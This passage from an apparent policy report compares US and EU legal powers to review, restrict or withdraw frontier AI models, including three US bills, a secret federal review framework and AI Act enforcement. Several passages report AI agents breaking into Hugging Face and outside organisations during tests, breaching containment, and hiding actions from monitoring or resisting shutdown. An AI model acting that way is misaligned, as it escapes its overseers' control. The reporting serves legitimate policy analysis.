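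OpenAI had nothing to appeal because it had agreed to the government's request, though its agreement may not have been entirely voluntary. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer that hears this will probably treat the next request as an order, but it will have no written order to challenge in court.

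### Emergency powers in three bills

All three main proposals would replace this improvised power with a statutory one. The FRONTIER Act and Lieu's House bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), date from July. Politico published the third, Anthropic's draft, on 16 October, after the company circulated it privately in Congress.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
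| Who issues the order | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request |
| What justifies it | An imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already happened | A foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| The developer's chance to respond first | Yes, unless the danger is too urgent | None | Yes, in court |
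| First review by a court | After a final order, up to 45 days later | As soon as the developer petitions, within 60 days | Before the order |
| The court's deference to officials | High | Not specified | None |

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed procedure. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement that the risk exists. The developer then has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary must show "adequate evidence" and give the developer all the information behind the order. To keep the restriction beyond 45 days, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times, with a new finding each time.

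Every order must state the conditions that would end it. An order can apply to only some users, purposes or means of access, so officials could block a model's hacking functions and leave the rest available. According to Rep. Trahan's office, "imminent catastrophic risk" means a present or impending catastrophic risk, so a model that anyone could use to shut down a power grid might qualify even if nobody was yet planning to do so.

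The June restriction lasted 18 days, so a provisional order under this procedure could have covered all of it. Congress would have received a copy of the order within three days, and the Secretary would have had to publish the decision to lift it, with reasons. But the Secretary would not have had to publish the order itself, and a court could have reviewed it in that time only on a claim that the law was unconstitutional. The hearing officer would also have worked for the Secretary who issued the order.

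The bill rules out any other federal restriction based on imminent catastrophic risk, but officials could try to avoid that limit by giving a different reason. The June letter relied on the risk that the models would reach foreign military intelligence services, and a future Secretary could argue that this risk is a separate ground. The clause would be stronger if it covered every restriction based on what a model can do.

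The AI Kill Switch Act mainly concerns models that act outside human control. It would require large companies that offer models as a hosted service to be able to shut them down. After a "covered incident", the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response. Such incidents include a model interfering with its own shutdown, hiding an action from monitoring, or doing something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage.

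Several of these require no injury, which is sensible for warning signs. But the Secretary could not act on a dangerous ability that nobody had yet used. Incidents during structured testing don't count either, and OpenAI could have argued that this exclusion covered the break-in at Hugging Face.

The bill's appeal process is weak. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The order has no expiry date, and the fine for disobeying it is up to $20 million a day. The company can at least go directly to a federal appeals court.

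Anthropic's draft goes furthest in protecting the developer. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that to block a model, the Commerce Department would have to make a detailed case to a judge, who would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators. The judge would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

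The draft would also bar all other federal officials, as well as state legislatures and courts, from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. According to Politico, the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. A model that helped someone make a chemical or nuclear weapon would apparently not qualify.

The standard is also narrower than the one Anthropic proposed in June. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported that the company wanted governments to be able to block models with a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". A model that could help a skilled group prepare a biological attack over the next two years poses a significant risk, but a judge might not call the risk imminent.

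*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic told lawmakers it would rewrite the preemption wording in its draft bill, which was "not precise enough". Its head of federal affairs added that the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) replies that the terms are not good even as a compromise.

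The draft has an independent judge look at the evidence early, which is a clear advantage, but it leaves the model available while officials prepare their case. A better rule would let officials restrict a model at once but make them go to court within a week. American surveillance law has a similar rule. In an emergency, the attorney general can authorise surveillance of a suspected foreign agent, but must apply to a special court within seven days.

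### Should developers need permission?

Prior approval would go further than any of these bills. The argument for it has four premises:

1. Some releases do harm that no later order can undo.
2. Some developers will release a dangerous model anyway, because most of the harm falls on others.
3. Testers can usually recognise a dangerous model before its release.
4. Officials who have to prove the danger first will often act too late.

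Some harm is irreversible, most obviously when a developer publishes weights. The premise about incentives is reasonable because, although Anthropic held back Mythos Preview without being ordered to, a law has to work for the least careful developer too.

The claim about testers is the weakest. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) treats aircraft certification, drug approval and nuclear licensing as possible templates for AI regulation. But an aircraft has a fairly well-defined use, and engineers have had decades to develop the tests. A frontier model has far more uses, and a series of failed attacks is only weak evidence that it is safe.

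An emergency order from officials may come in time if the model is hosted and well monitored, but it will come too late if the weights have already been published.

Opponents also assume that no developer can prove a general-purpose model safe, so an honest official would never approve one. The law could avoid this problem by requiring something testable, such as safeguards that withstand a published set of attacks. But a model that passed might still be dangerous in a way nobody had tested.

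Opponents also argue that requiring permission delays releases, which matters to defenders who need the newest model. After the June order, Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer predicted that unexplained restrictions would make companies "slow-walk new models", according to R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*. Clear rules would reduce that effect, but companies would still have to wait for permission. A rule for American companies also does little to restrict foreign companies, whose open models are only months behind in cyber ability.

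The most serious objection is that an administration could use this power for political favour. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives one party's national committee early access to a model before an election, or holds back a company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family has invested. Both cases are hypothetical, but there are grounds for suspicion. In February the Defense Department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to the Brennan Center, a federal judge concluded that the designation was an unconstitutional abuse of power. The administration's allies deny that the dispute influenced the June order.

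Officials can also abuse an emergency power, as critics of the June order suspect. But to stop a model with an emergency order, an official has to sign the order and give a reason, while under prior approval an official can stop a model by not answering the request for approval.

These arguments support requiring developers to get approval before they publish the weights of very capable models, because a mistake there is permanent. For hosted models, the power to delay a release briefly and to issue an emergency order should give most of the protection with less opportunity for favouritism.

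### Is a model a form of speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop speech before anyone hears it. If a model counts as speech, a law requiring permission to release it could be unconstitutional.

The closest precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s the US government required a licence to export encryption software, and a mathematician, Daniel Bernstein, sued for the right to publish his encryption program, Snuffle. A federal appeals court sided with him in 1999 because programmers use source code to communicate ideas. The court later withdrew that opinion, so it is not binding. In 2000 another appeals court agreed in *Junger v. Daley* that source code is protected as speech, but held that courts should also consider what the code does.

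Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but not weights, which are machine instructions that people can't read. The amendment probably also protects what people write with a model's help. An order against a hosted model might raise a free-speech question even if the model's weights are not speech, because the order would take away a tool people use to write.

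Even if the First Amendment applies, licensing can be lawful. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court ruled that a state board that approves films before cinemas can show them must bear the burden of proof, decide quickly, and go to court promptly to stop a film. The Court later relaxed these rules for permits that don't depend on what the applicant wants to say, but it still required clear standards and effective court review. A government would argue that it restricts models based on their capabilities, not on the opinions in their output.

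That argument works for a rule about hacking ability, but it would fail if officials demanded changes to a model's political answers in exchange for permission. The Center for American Progress fears they might do this in secret.

Prior approval is more vulnerable than an emergency order here, because it places the burden on the developer. While a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act is in force, courts can hear a claim that the Act itself is unconstitutional, but perhaps not a claim that officials used it to punish one company for its views. Congress could fix this by allowing both claims.

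Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, accepts that it is unclear whether weights are speech but would still build First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme. That seems right, since a fair scheme would need clear standards and quick court review even if weights were not speech.

### Matching safeguards to dangers

Each safeguard deals with a particular way in which a restriction can go wrong.

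| Danger | Safeguard | What happened in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Officials treat similar models differently | A written standard, published in advance | Officials published no standard |
| Officials hide their motive, or the developer doesn't know what to fix | Written reasons, including what would end the order | The government gave the public no reasons |
| A temporary order becomes permanent | An expiry date, with new evidence for each renewal | The licence requirement had no end date |
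| A mistaken or unlawful order stays in force | Court review within days | The order ended before any known ruling |
| Classified evidence leaks, or hides a weak case | A secure hearing with cleared lawyers | Officials showed the public no evidence |
| Officials make private deals with companies | Prompt notice to the legislature | Members of Congress had to ask for details |

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) claimed on 26 June that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a powerful model approved. The government could publish a written standard without waiting for Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could publish a temporary export-control category listing the technical features that concern the department. Every developer could then check its own models against the same text.

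Classified evidence is harder to handle. The FRONTIER Act entitles the developer to all the information behind an order and makes no exception for classified material. Officials might then leave their best evidence out of the case for an order, or break the rule by withholding it. Large developers could keep a few lawyers and engineers with security clearances, who would see the evidence in a secure room and argue about it before a judge. The company's managers would get an unclassified summary. A judge should also be able to give less weight to evidence the developer's side has had no chance to answer.

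Notifying Congress would expose a bad order but not necessarily end it. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to be able to override a restriction. But under a 1983 Supreme Court ruling, Congress can cancel an executive decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto. It would be more effective to end every order after a fixed total time, such as a year, unless Congress extended it. This would also prevent the unlimited renewals that the FRONTIER Act allows.

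The duty to notify should also cover informal requests. Otherwise officials could avoid every safeguard by asking a company to wait, as they did with GPT-5.6. A simple rule would require officials to put any request to delay or limit a release in writing and send it to the relevant committees of Congress the day they make it. The request would expire after 14 days.

### Where an order cannot work

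An order to restrict a model works only if somebody who receives it controls the model. Officials can ask hosting websites to remove published weights, but this doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded. The AI Kill Switch Act doesn't address this problem, since its definition covers companies that provide access to models through a hosted service.

Even for a hosted model, an order may achieve little if an equally capable model is freely available. The four members of Congress therefore asked whether unrestricted open models also had the abilities that worried the Commerce Department. If so, the June order stopped law-abiding customers from using two models while attackers could switch to another. Before issuing an order, officials should have to compare the model with the available alternatives and say how much time they expect the order to gain.

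An order can also stop more than officials intend, as in June, when a restriction on foreign users cut off American customers too. The AI Kill Switch Act would have the officials who write its rules consider milder steps, such as slowing a model down, disabling one ability or moving customers to an earlier version. Developers would have to build and test these controls in advance. Hospitals and power companies that rely on a frontier model would need a backup, because even a justified order could otherwise interrupt their work.

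## The United States: a federal review process whose rules are secret

Federal review of frontier models is based on Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order is public, but the White House refuses to publish the seven-page framework that sets out how the reviews work.

### What the order provides

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) carries the full text. Much of it is about cyber defence. Agencies must harden their own computers, help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, and form a clearinghouse where companies and officials coordinate the search for software flaws.

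Section 3 deals with new models, in four steps:

1. Security agencies develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities and set a threshold.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on passes that threshold, which would make it a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting White House advisers and the federal cybersecurity agency.
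3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Each step is voluntary for the developer, and the section states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence or permit. The order also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so a developer can't rely on it to challenge the NSA's decision, nor can a company rely on it to challenge being left off the list of partners.

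The time limit of "up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a developer could offer three days and still follow the order. The period also ends when the partners get the model, which may be long before the public does. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order neither defines a trusted partner nor limits how long partners can have the model to themselves. In theory, a model could stay with the government and a few favoured companies indefinitely.

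The order cites no particular statute. Just Security argues that it therefore had to be voluntary, because courts would quickly block a compulsory scheme without a plausible legal basis.

### What has leaked about the framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials went through the text with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that companies outside the process would not see the framework.

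People briefed on the meetings soon described some of the contents. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It excludes open models and specifies that nothing in it restricts them after release. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that officials asked for models that were nearly ready to launch, and that a mix of officials would run the reviews instead of one agency.

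This account doesn't quite match the order, which selects models by cyber ability and does not distinguish between open and closed models. It is unclear whether the NSA's threshold still determines which models are covered, or whether a model must also meet the other conditions.

The framework also reportedly requires secure storage, detailed logs and limits on employees' access during the review. Because its seven pages are unpublished, it is unclear whose employees the limits cover. Nolan takes them to mean that a developer's own staff might lose access to their model, which would seriously restrict internal use. But the order asks for "insider-risk" protections when the government has access to a model, so the limits may apply to officials instead.

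### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act. It sued on 1 September and asked for a preliminary injunction. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) lists the defendants as the Commerce and Treasury departments and two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology.

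The first response came within two weeks. Officials had blacked out nearly everything in its 132 pages except the names of two people taking part in the discussions (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). On 15 September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the text of the framework, the terms on which companies join the clearinghouse, the documents naming trusted partners, and the legal authority for the scheme.

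On 30 October the government refused to release any of it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index that came with it. Officials had found 30 records, 60 pages in all:

| Record | Date in 2026 | Main grounds for withholding it |
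|---|---|---|
| Draft of the executive order, 7 pages | 24 May | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| The framework, 7 pages | 31 July | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cyber information, internal deliberation |
| 28 emails and letters naming trusted partners, 46 pages | 25 June to 17 September | National security, the same 2015 law, confidential business information |

Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds, and some look open to challenge. The national security exemption protects only properly classified information. The order classifies the tests and the threshold but not the framework. In August, a White House official defended the secrecy by saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". A judge could reasonably ask when officials classified the framework and why. Courts also tend to reject the exemption for internal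 deliberation when an agency uses it to hide a rule it applies, though the government is also relying on a separate privilege for presidential communications.

The draft order is the government's only record on legal authority. The search found no separate legal justification for the framework written by officials after June, and it should have found one if it existed.

### How companies become trusted partners

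The index is also the best public evidence of how the government chooses partners. According to the index, the 28 records are messages telling AI developers which partners officials had cleared, and the names came from confidential customer lists that the developers had submitted. Developers therefore seem to nominate their own customers for officials to approve or reject. A hospital or bank that isn't already a customer of a leading developer may have no way to become a partner.

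Officials were clearing partners by 25 June, more than five weeks before the framework existed, and OpenAI began its limited launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June. The framework probably records some of what officials were already doing.

De Mooy (2026) reports in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that about 100 organisations had early access in August, with no published criteria for selecting them. She calls the list of organisations potentially the most consequential part of the process, because early access to a powerful model is valuable and researchers and small firms have no standing to negotiate for it. The law firm A&O Shearman has advised companies to approach the relevant agencies early and position themselves for selection. This is sensible advice while the criteria are unknown, but the approach favours companies with good lobbyists.

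Allied governments also don't know what the framework permits. Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. It evidently doesn't prevent all sharing, since Britain's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November before its release. But a British official planning next year's tests has no published text to rely on.

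### The case for speed and secrecy

The administration wants defenders to get the best models quickly. In its order, it promises rapid deployment of "the best and most secure technology." CFR's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War to Itself* describes the strategy as a window of opportunity in which American companies and agencies repair as many flaws as possible before adversaries have similar tools. An executive order suits that aim because it can take effect faster than legislation. Officials finished the framework 59 days after the order was signed, while the bills introduced in Congress in July are still waiting for a vote.

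In August, officials gave no detailed public reason for the secrecy. Their October letter claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". This argument is plausible for at least two kinds of information. A developer that knew the exact threshold could hold back a model's performance to stay below it, and a hacker who knew which companies had an unreleased model would know whom to attack. But Anthropic published the names of its launch partners for Mythos Preview, so it evidently thought the second risk was acceptable.

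A columnist at Semafor suggests a more innocent explanation, that the methods are still too immature to contain much worth hiding. If so, publishing them would reveal little to an adversary and would let outside experts help improve them.

Speed doesn't depend on secrecy in any case. The government could have reviewed GPT-5.6 just as quickly under published rules.

### Critics on the left and right

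The Center for American Progress, on the left, and the Foundation for American Innovation, on the right, both describe the process as licensing in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation had predicted this when the president signed the order, and saw the events of June as confirming it. The Center for American Progress considers the June restrictions on Anthropic an implicit threat to every other developer, which makes later cooperation hard to call voluntary. Jessica Ji of CSET calls the result a "soft compliance" system in which a company has no real room to refuse once the White House considers its model a security risk (quoted in 高, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*).

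This argument is hard to test because a company that cooperates out of fear looks much like one that cooperates willingly. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026), which fits either explanation. But OpenAI accepted a limited launch of GPT-5.6 that it plainly didn't want, which is fairly good evidence of pressure.

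In *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, Londoño (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute argues that secrecy defeats the purpose of testing, which is to give the public a second opinion on a developer's claims. If nobody knows who evaluated a model or what they checked, customers learn very little from its approval, and people will suspect favouritism whether it passes or fails. Londoño also asks whether a developer would still be liable for harm if it made a false safety claim and the government approved the model. The objection to secrecy is convincing about public trust but a little too broad, since a secret test can still find a flaw that the developer then repairs.

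Smaller developers have a commercial complaint. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview, and that a coalition of left and right groups wants the text published. Exemption spares these developers the work of a review, but Nolan found that some worry customers will prefer closed models with apparent government approval.

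The critics disagree about what should replace the process. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, with safeguards. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute objects that the administration is creating something more burdensome than President Biden's rules. They could still agree that the rules should be published. De Mooy cites export controls as a useful precedent. For decades, these listed the encryption key lengths that required a licence, while the government kept its assessment methods classified.

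### The dispute over state laws

A president can't cancel state laws by executive order, so the administration needs Congress to override California's, New York's and Illinois's rules on frontier models. To pressure the states in the meantime, the president ordered the Commerce Department in December 2025 to list burdensome state AI laws, and the White House considered using federal grants as leverage, according to 高.

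The White House argues that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security, as Fox News' *White House unveils its first federal AI framework* reports. This is a good argument for federal testing, which needs classified knowledge that no state has. It is a weaker argument against state disclosure rules, because a company can publish a frontier AI framework or report an incident to California without involving classified information.

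Developers also complain that they must follow different laws in different states. For now, the three state laws share most of their wording, so complying with all of them costs little more than complying with one. The complaint would be stronger if the laws diverged, for instance if California alone limited how much computing power developers could use for research, as its SB 27 proposes.

The leading companies want different things. OpenAI's Chris Lehane has suggested letting large states pass similar laws and then asking Congress to adopt the result nationally. Anthropic opposed preempting state laws unless the federal replacement was at least as strong. But its draft bill in October contained preemption wording, which it then promised to rewrite. Google prefers an industry-backed body under federal supervision for frontier models, and updates to existing law for problems such as children's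 safety.

Anthropic's condition is the right one, but the current federal process is far from meeting it. If Congress preempted the state laws now and left Executive Order 14409 as the federal alternative, it would replace published duties backed by fines with a secret arrangement that developers could leave.

### Congress after the elections

The November elections chose a new Congress, but the old one can still pass the pending bills until early January. In the House, the FRONTIER Act would put a new under secretary of commerce in charge, the AI Security and Innovation Act an enlarged CAISI, and the AI Kill Switch Act the Secretary of Homeland Security. Jay Obernolte sponsors the first two bills, so they are not strictly rivals, but nobody has explained how the under secretary and CAISI would divide the work.

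Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a six-point AI safety framework on 7 October. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that under it, NIST would set standards for frontier models, including open ones. The government and outside groups would then test models continuously, and independent auditors would check compliance. Developers would have to disclose risks and report incidents, including cases where a model improves itself unsafely without human instruction.

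Cantwell's framework would cover much more than the executive order does. A committee aide suggested dividing the tests by expertise, with national security agencies testing models for knowledge of biological and nuclear weapons and private testers checking for deception and escapes from test environments. But the framework has no legislative text, and Cantwell's staff have not settled the penalties. It is a plan for 2027, and its prospects depend heavily on who runs the committee.

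The Republican majority leader, John Thune, has been preparing an AI bill without Cantwell. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the committee, wants a role for "independent judges" of AI safety and a federal standard that deals with the patchwork of state laws. The parties could conceivably trade published testing standards for preemption of state laws. They would find it harder to agree on whether testing should be compulsory, because Republicans have mostly favoured voluntary standards and Cantwell's plan would not leave the choice to developers.

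### What a cyber test misses

Suppose a model is mediocre at hacking but could guide a novice through making a dangerous biological virus. It would not reach a cyber threshold, so under the order it would not be a covered frontier model and the 30-day review would not apply. The reported wording about "national security risks" might be broad enough to include it, but a developer can't tell. Other federal testers may still examine it under separate voluntary agreements.

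The review also leaves out loss of control, except where a model escapes by hacking. Even then, the review starts only when a developer plans to release a model. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, a stage the order doesn't cover. Theft is partly addressed elsewhere, in a presidential memorandum of 5 June that tells security agencies to help industry protect data centres and advanced AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

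The exclusion of open models is the strangest gap, because their release is irreversible. The process could have invited American companies to submit a model before publishing its weights, without restricting the model afterwards, although a voluntary American process was unlikely to attract Chinese developers such as Moonshot or Alibaba.

The order provides no new money for any of this. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in fiscal 2027. It also notes that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers.

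### The six requirements

| Requirement | In writing | In practice | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal footing | An executive order that cites no particular statute | Developers cooperate, with export controls in the background | Weak |
| Coverage | Models above a classified cyber threshold | Closed models that developers volunteer | Weak |
| Mandate | The NSA director designates models, and three departments design the process | Several officials share the work | Weak |
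| Testing | Voluntary access for up to 30 days | Leading developers submit models | Fair |
| Disclosure | Classified tests and no duty to publish the rules | Officials withhold the rules and the list of partners | Very weak |
| Bounded power to restrict | No such power, and a disclaimer of licensing | Export controls and informal requests | Very weak |

Testing is the best part of the arrangement. The NSA has expertise in cyber attacks that few civilian bodies can match, and the government has seen important models early. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports, for example, that Google gave the government access to the 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. But access depends on each company's continued goodwill, and outsiders can't judge the quality of the tests.

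Using an ability threshold instead of a compute limit also has some merit, because officials can update the threshold quickly. However, they could also change it to suit one company without anyone outside noticing.

The mandate is weak mainly because nobody is clearly accountable. It names the National Cyber Director, the Treasury Secretary and the Commerce Secretary as joint leaders but makes no single department or official responsible for dealing with developers, so each could blame the others if a review went wrong.

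Disclosure would be the easiest failing to correct, because the president could publish the framework and the criteria for partners without any new law.

Limits on the power to restrict a model are harder to add because the order disclaims that power. It therefore sets no standard of evidence or time limit for a restriction and provides no appeal. Officials can still restrict a model under export-control law, as they did ten days after the president signed the order.

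## The European Union: binding duties enforced by the AI Office

The European Union regulates frontier models through the AI Act of 2024. The Act binds every provider, meaning any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it has its headquarters. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces these rules and can fine providers that break them.

The Act's nearest equivalent to "frontier model", a term it doesn't use, is the general-purpose model "with systemic risk". The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, or from other models with an equivalent impact. Systemic risks include security risks, but also serious effects on fundamental rights and society as a whole.

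### How a model enters the category

The European Commission's *Article 51*, which carries the text as amended to July 2026, sets out two ways for a model to be classified as posing systemic risk. A model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", which officials assess with benchmarks and other technical tools. The Act presumes a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, using criteria such as its size, benchmark results and number of users.

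A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can then argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite passing the threshold, and the Commission decides whether to accept that argument.

This combination avoids several of the gaps in the American FRONTIER Act. The model in the earlier example, trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, falls outside that bill but is far above the European threshold. The Commission can lower its threshold as well as raise it, and can cover a dangerous model below the threshold by designating it. Publishing the weights doesn't exempt a model with systemic risk from the Act.

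A low threshold burdens providers of models well behind the frontier, who must do a lot of paperwork or ask for an exemption. But under the Commission's guidelines, people who modify someone else's model generally become providers only if the change uses more than a third of the original training computation, so a university that lightly adjusts a downloaded model would not normally take on a provider's duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these guidelines are not legally binding, though the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

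### What the provider must do

Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including adversarial tests, in which people try to make the model misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack. This last duty covers theft of the model's weights. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

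The Act states these duties broadly, without specifying what level of risk is unacceptable or how many days "undue delay" allows. Its definition of a serious incident covers deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The theft of a model's weights might not meet this definition if the thief has not yet used them.

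### The Code of Practice

Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice to fill in the details, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A provider that signs it agrees to take these steps:

1. Write a framework that sets out how it will assess risks, who is responsible, and what level of risk it will accept.
2. Identify the systemic risks of each model. The list must always include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.
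3. Measure those risks through its own tests and, in most cases, tests by qualified outsiders.
4. Compare the results with risk levels it defined in advance, leaving a margin for error, and go ahead only if the risk is acceptable.
5. Add safeguards to the model, and protect the weights against thieves, including its own staff.
6. Send the AI Office a report on the model, normally by the time it goes on sale, and keep the report current.

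The Code also sets deadlines for a provider's first report on a serious incident: two days after serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five after a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of weights, ten after a death, and 15 after other serious harm. A signatory must therefore report stolen weights even if no one has been hurt, which the three American state laws don't require.

Providers must use outside testers unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they have searched for qualified testers and failed to appoint any. Each provider also defines acceptable risk for itself, so two companies could reach different decisions about equally dangerous models. The AI Office can challenge a lenient definition only if it has staff who can show why the definition is wrong.

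By August 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI had signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

Refusing to sign the Code doesn't remove a provider's duties. According to Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, which reproduces the amended law, a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". The Commission's guidelines suggest that the provider compare its own measures with those in the Code and explain the differences. A non-signatory can therefore choose different methods, but it has to do more to justify them. This seems fair, since it gives companies a reason to sign a voluntary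 code without turning the experts' draft into law.

### The AI Office's powers

The Commission's powers to enforce these duties took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties themselves. They come from Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 of the AI Act.

| Power | When the Commission can use it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Request documents and information | To check compliance, or to help the scientific panel with its work | The request must give its legal basis, purpose and deadline |
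| Evaluate a model, with access up to and including source code | When the documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk | The AI Office must first consult a board of member states |
| Request safeguards | When an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" | There has to be an evaluation first |
| Request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Where "necessary and appropriate" | No specific standard of evidence |
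| Fine a provider | After a deliberate or negligent breach | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Read literally, the article on measures makes it easier to ask for a model's withdrawal than for better safeguards, because only the request for safeguards depends on an evaluation. A court would probably still expect strong evidence for a withdrawal, since EU law requires measures to be proportionate, but the Act would be clearer if it set out the standard of evidence.

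The fines are much larger than those in the American state laws. A company with €20 billion in turnover could pay up to €600 million. For a company with less than €500 million in turnover, the maximum is the fixed sum of €15 million.

Even so, a fine is the only penalty the Act provides for ignoring a request to withdraw a model. If a provider earned 10% of its worldwide turnover from one model in Europe, withdrawing it for a year would cost that 10%, whereas a single fine for refusing could take at most 3% of turnover. A large company would have other reasons to obey, including its customers and the threat of further fines, but a provider with few assets in Europe might not pay the fine.

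The European Commission calls technical dialogues with companies its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. If a company offers to fix a problem during one, the Commission can make the promise binding and close the matter. This can be much faster than imposing a fine, although outsiders can't easily tell a good settlement from a lenient one.

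### The first enforcement cases

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler recounts in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. More than 30 companies received requests, some about safety and others about copyright, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026).

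By then the Hugging Face break-in had made enforcement more urgent. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

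In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about their agents. One of Anthropic's models had gained access to three outside organisations during tests. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed.

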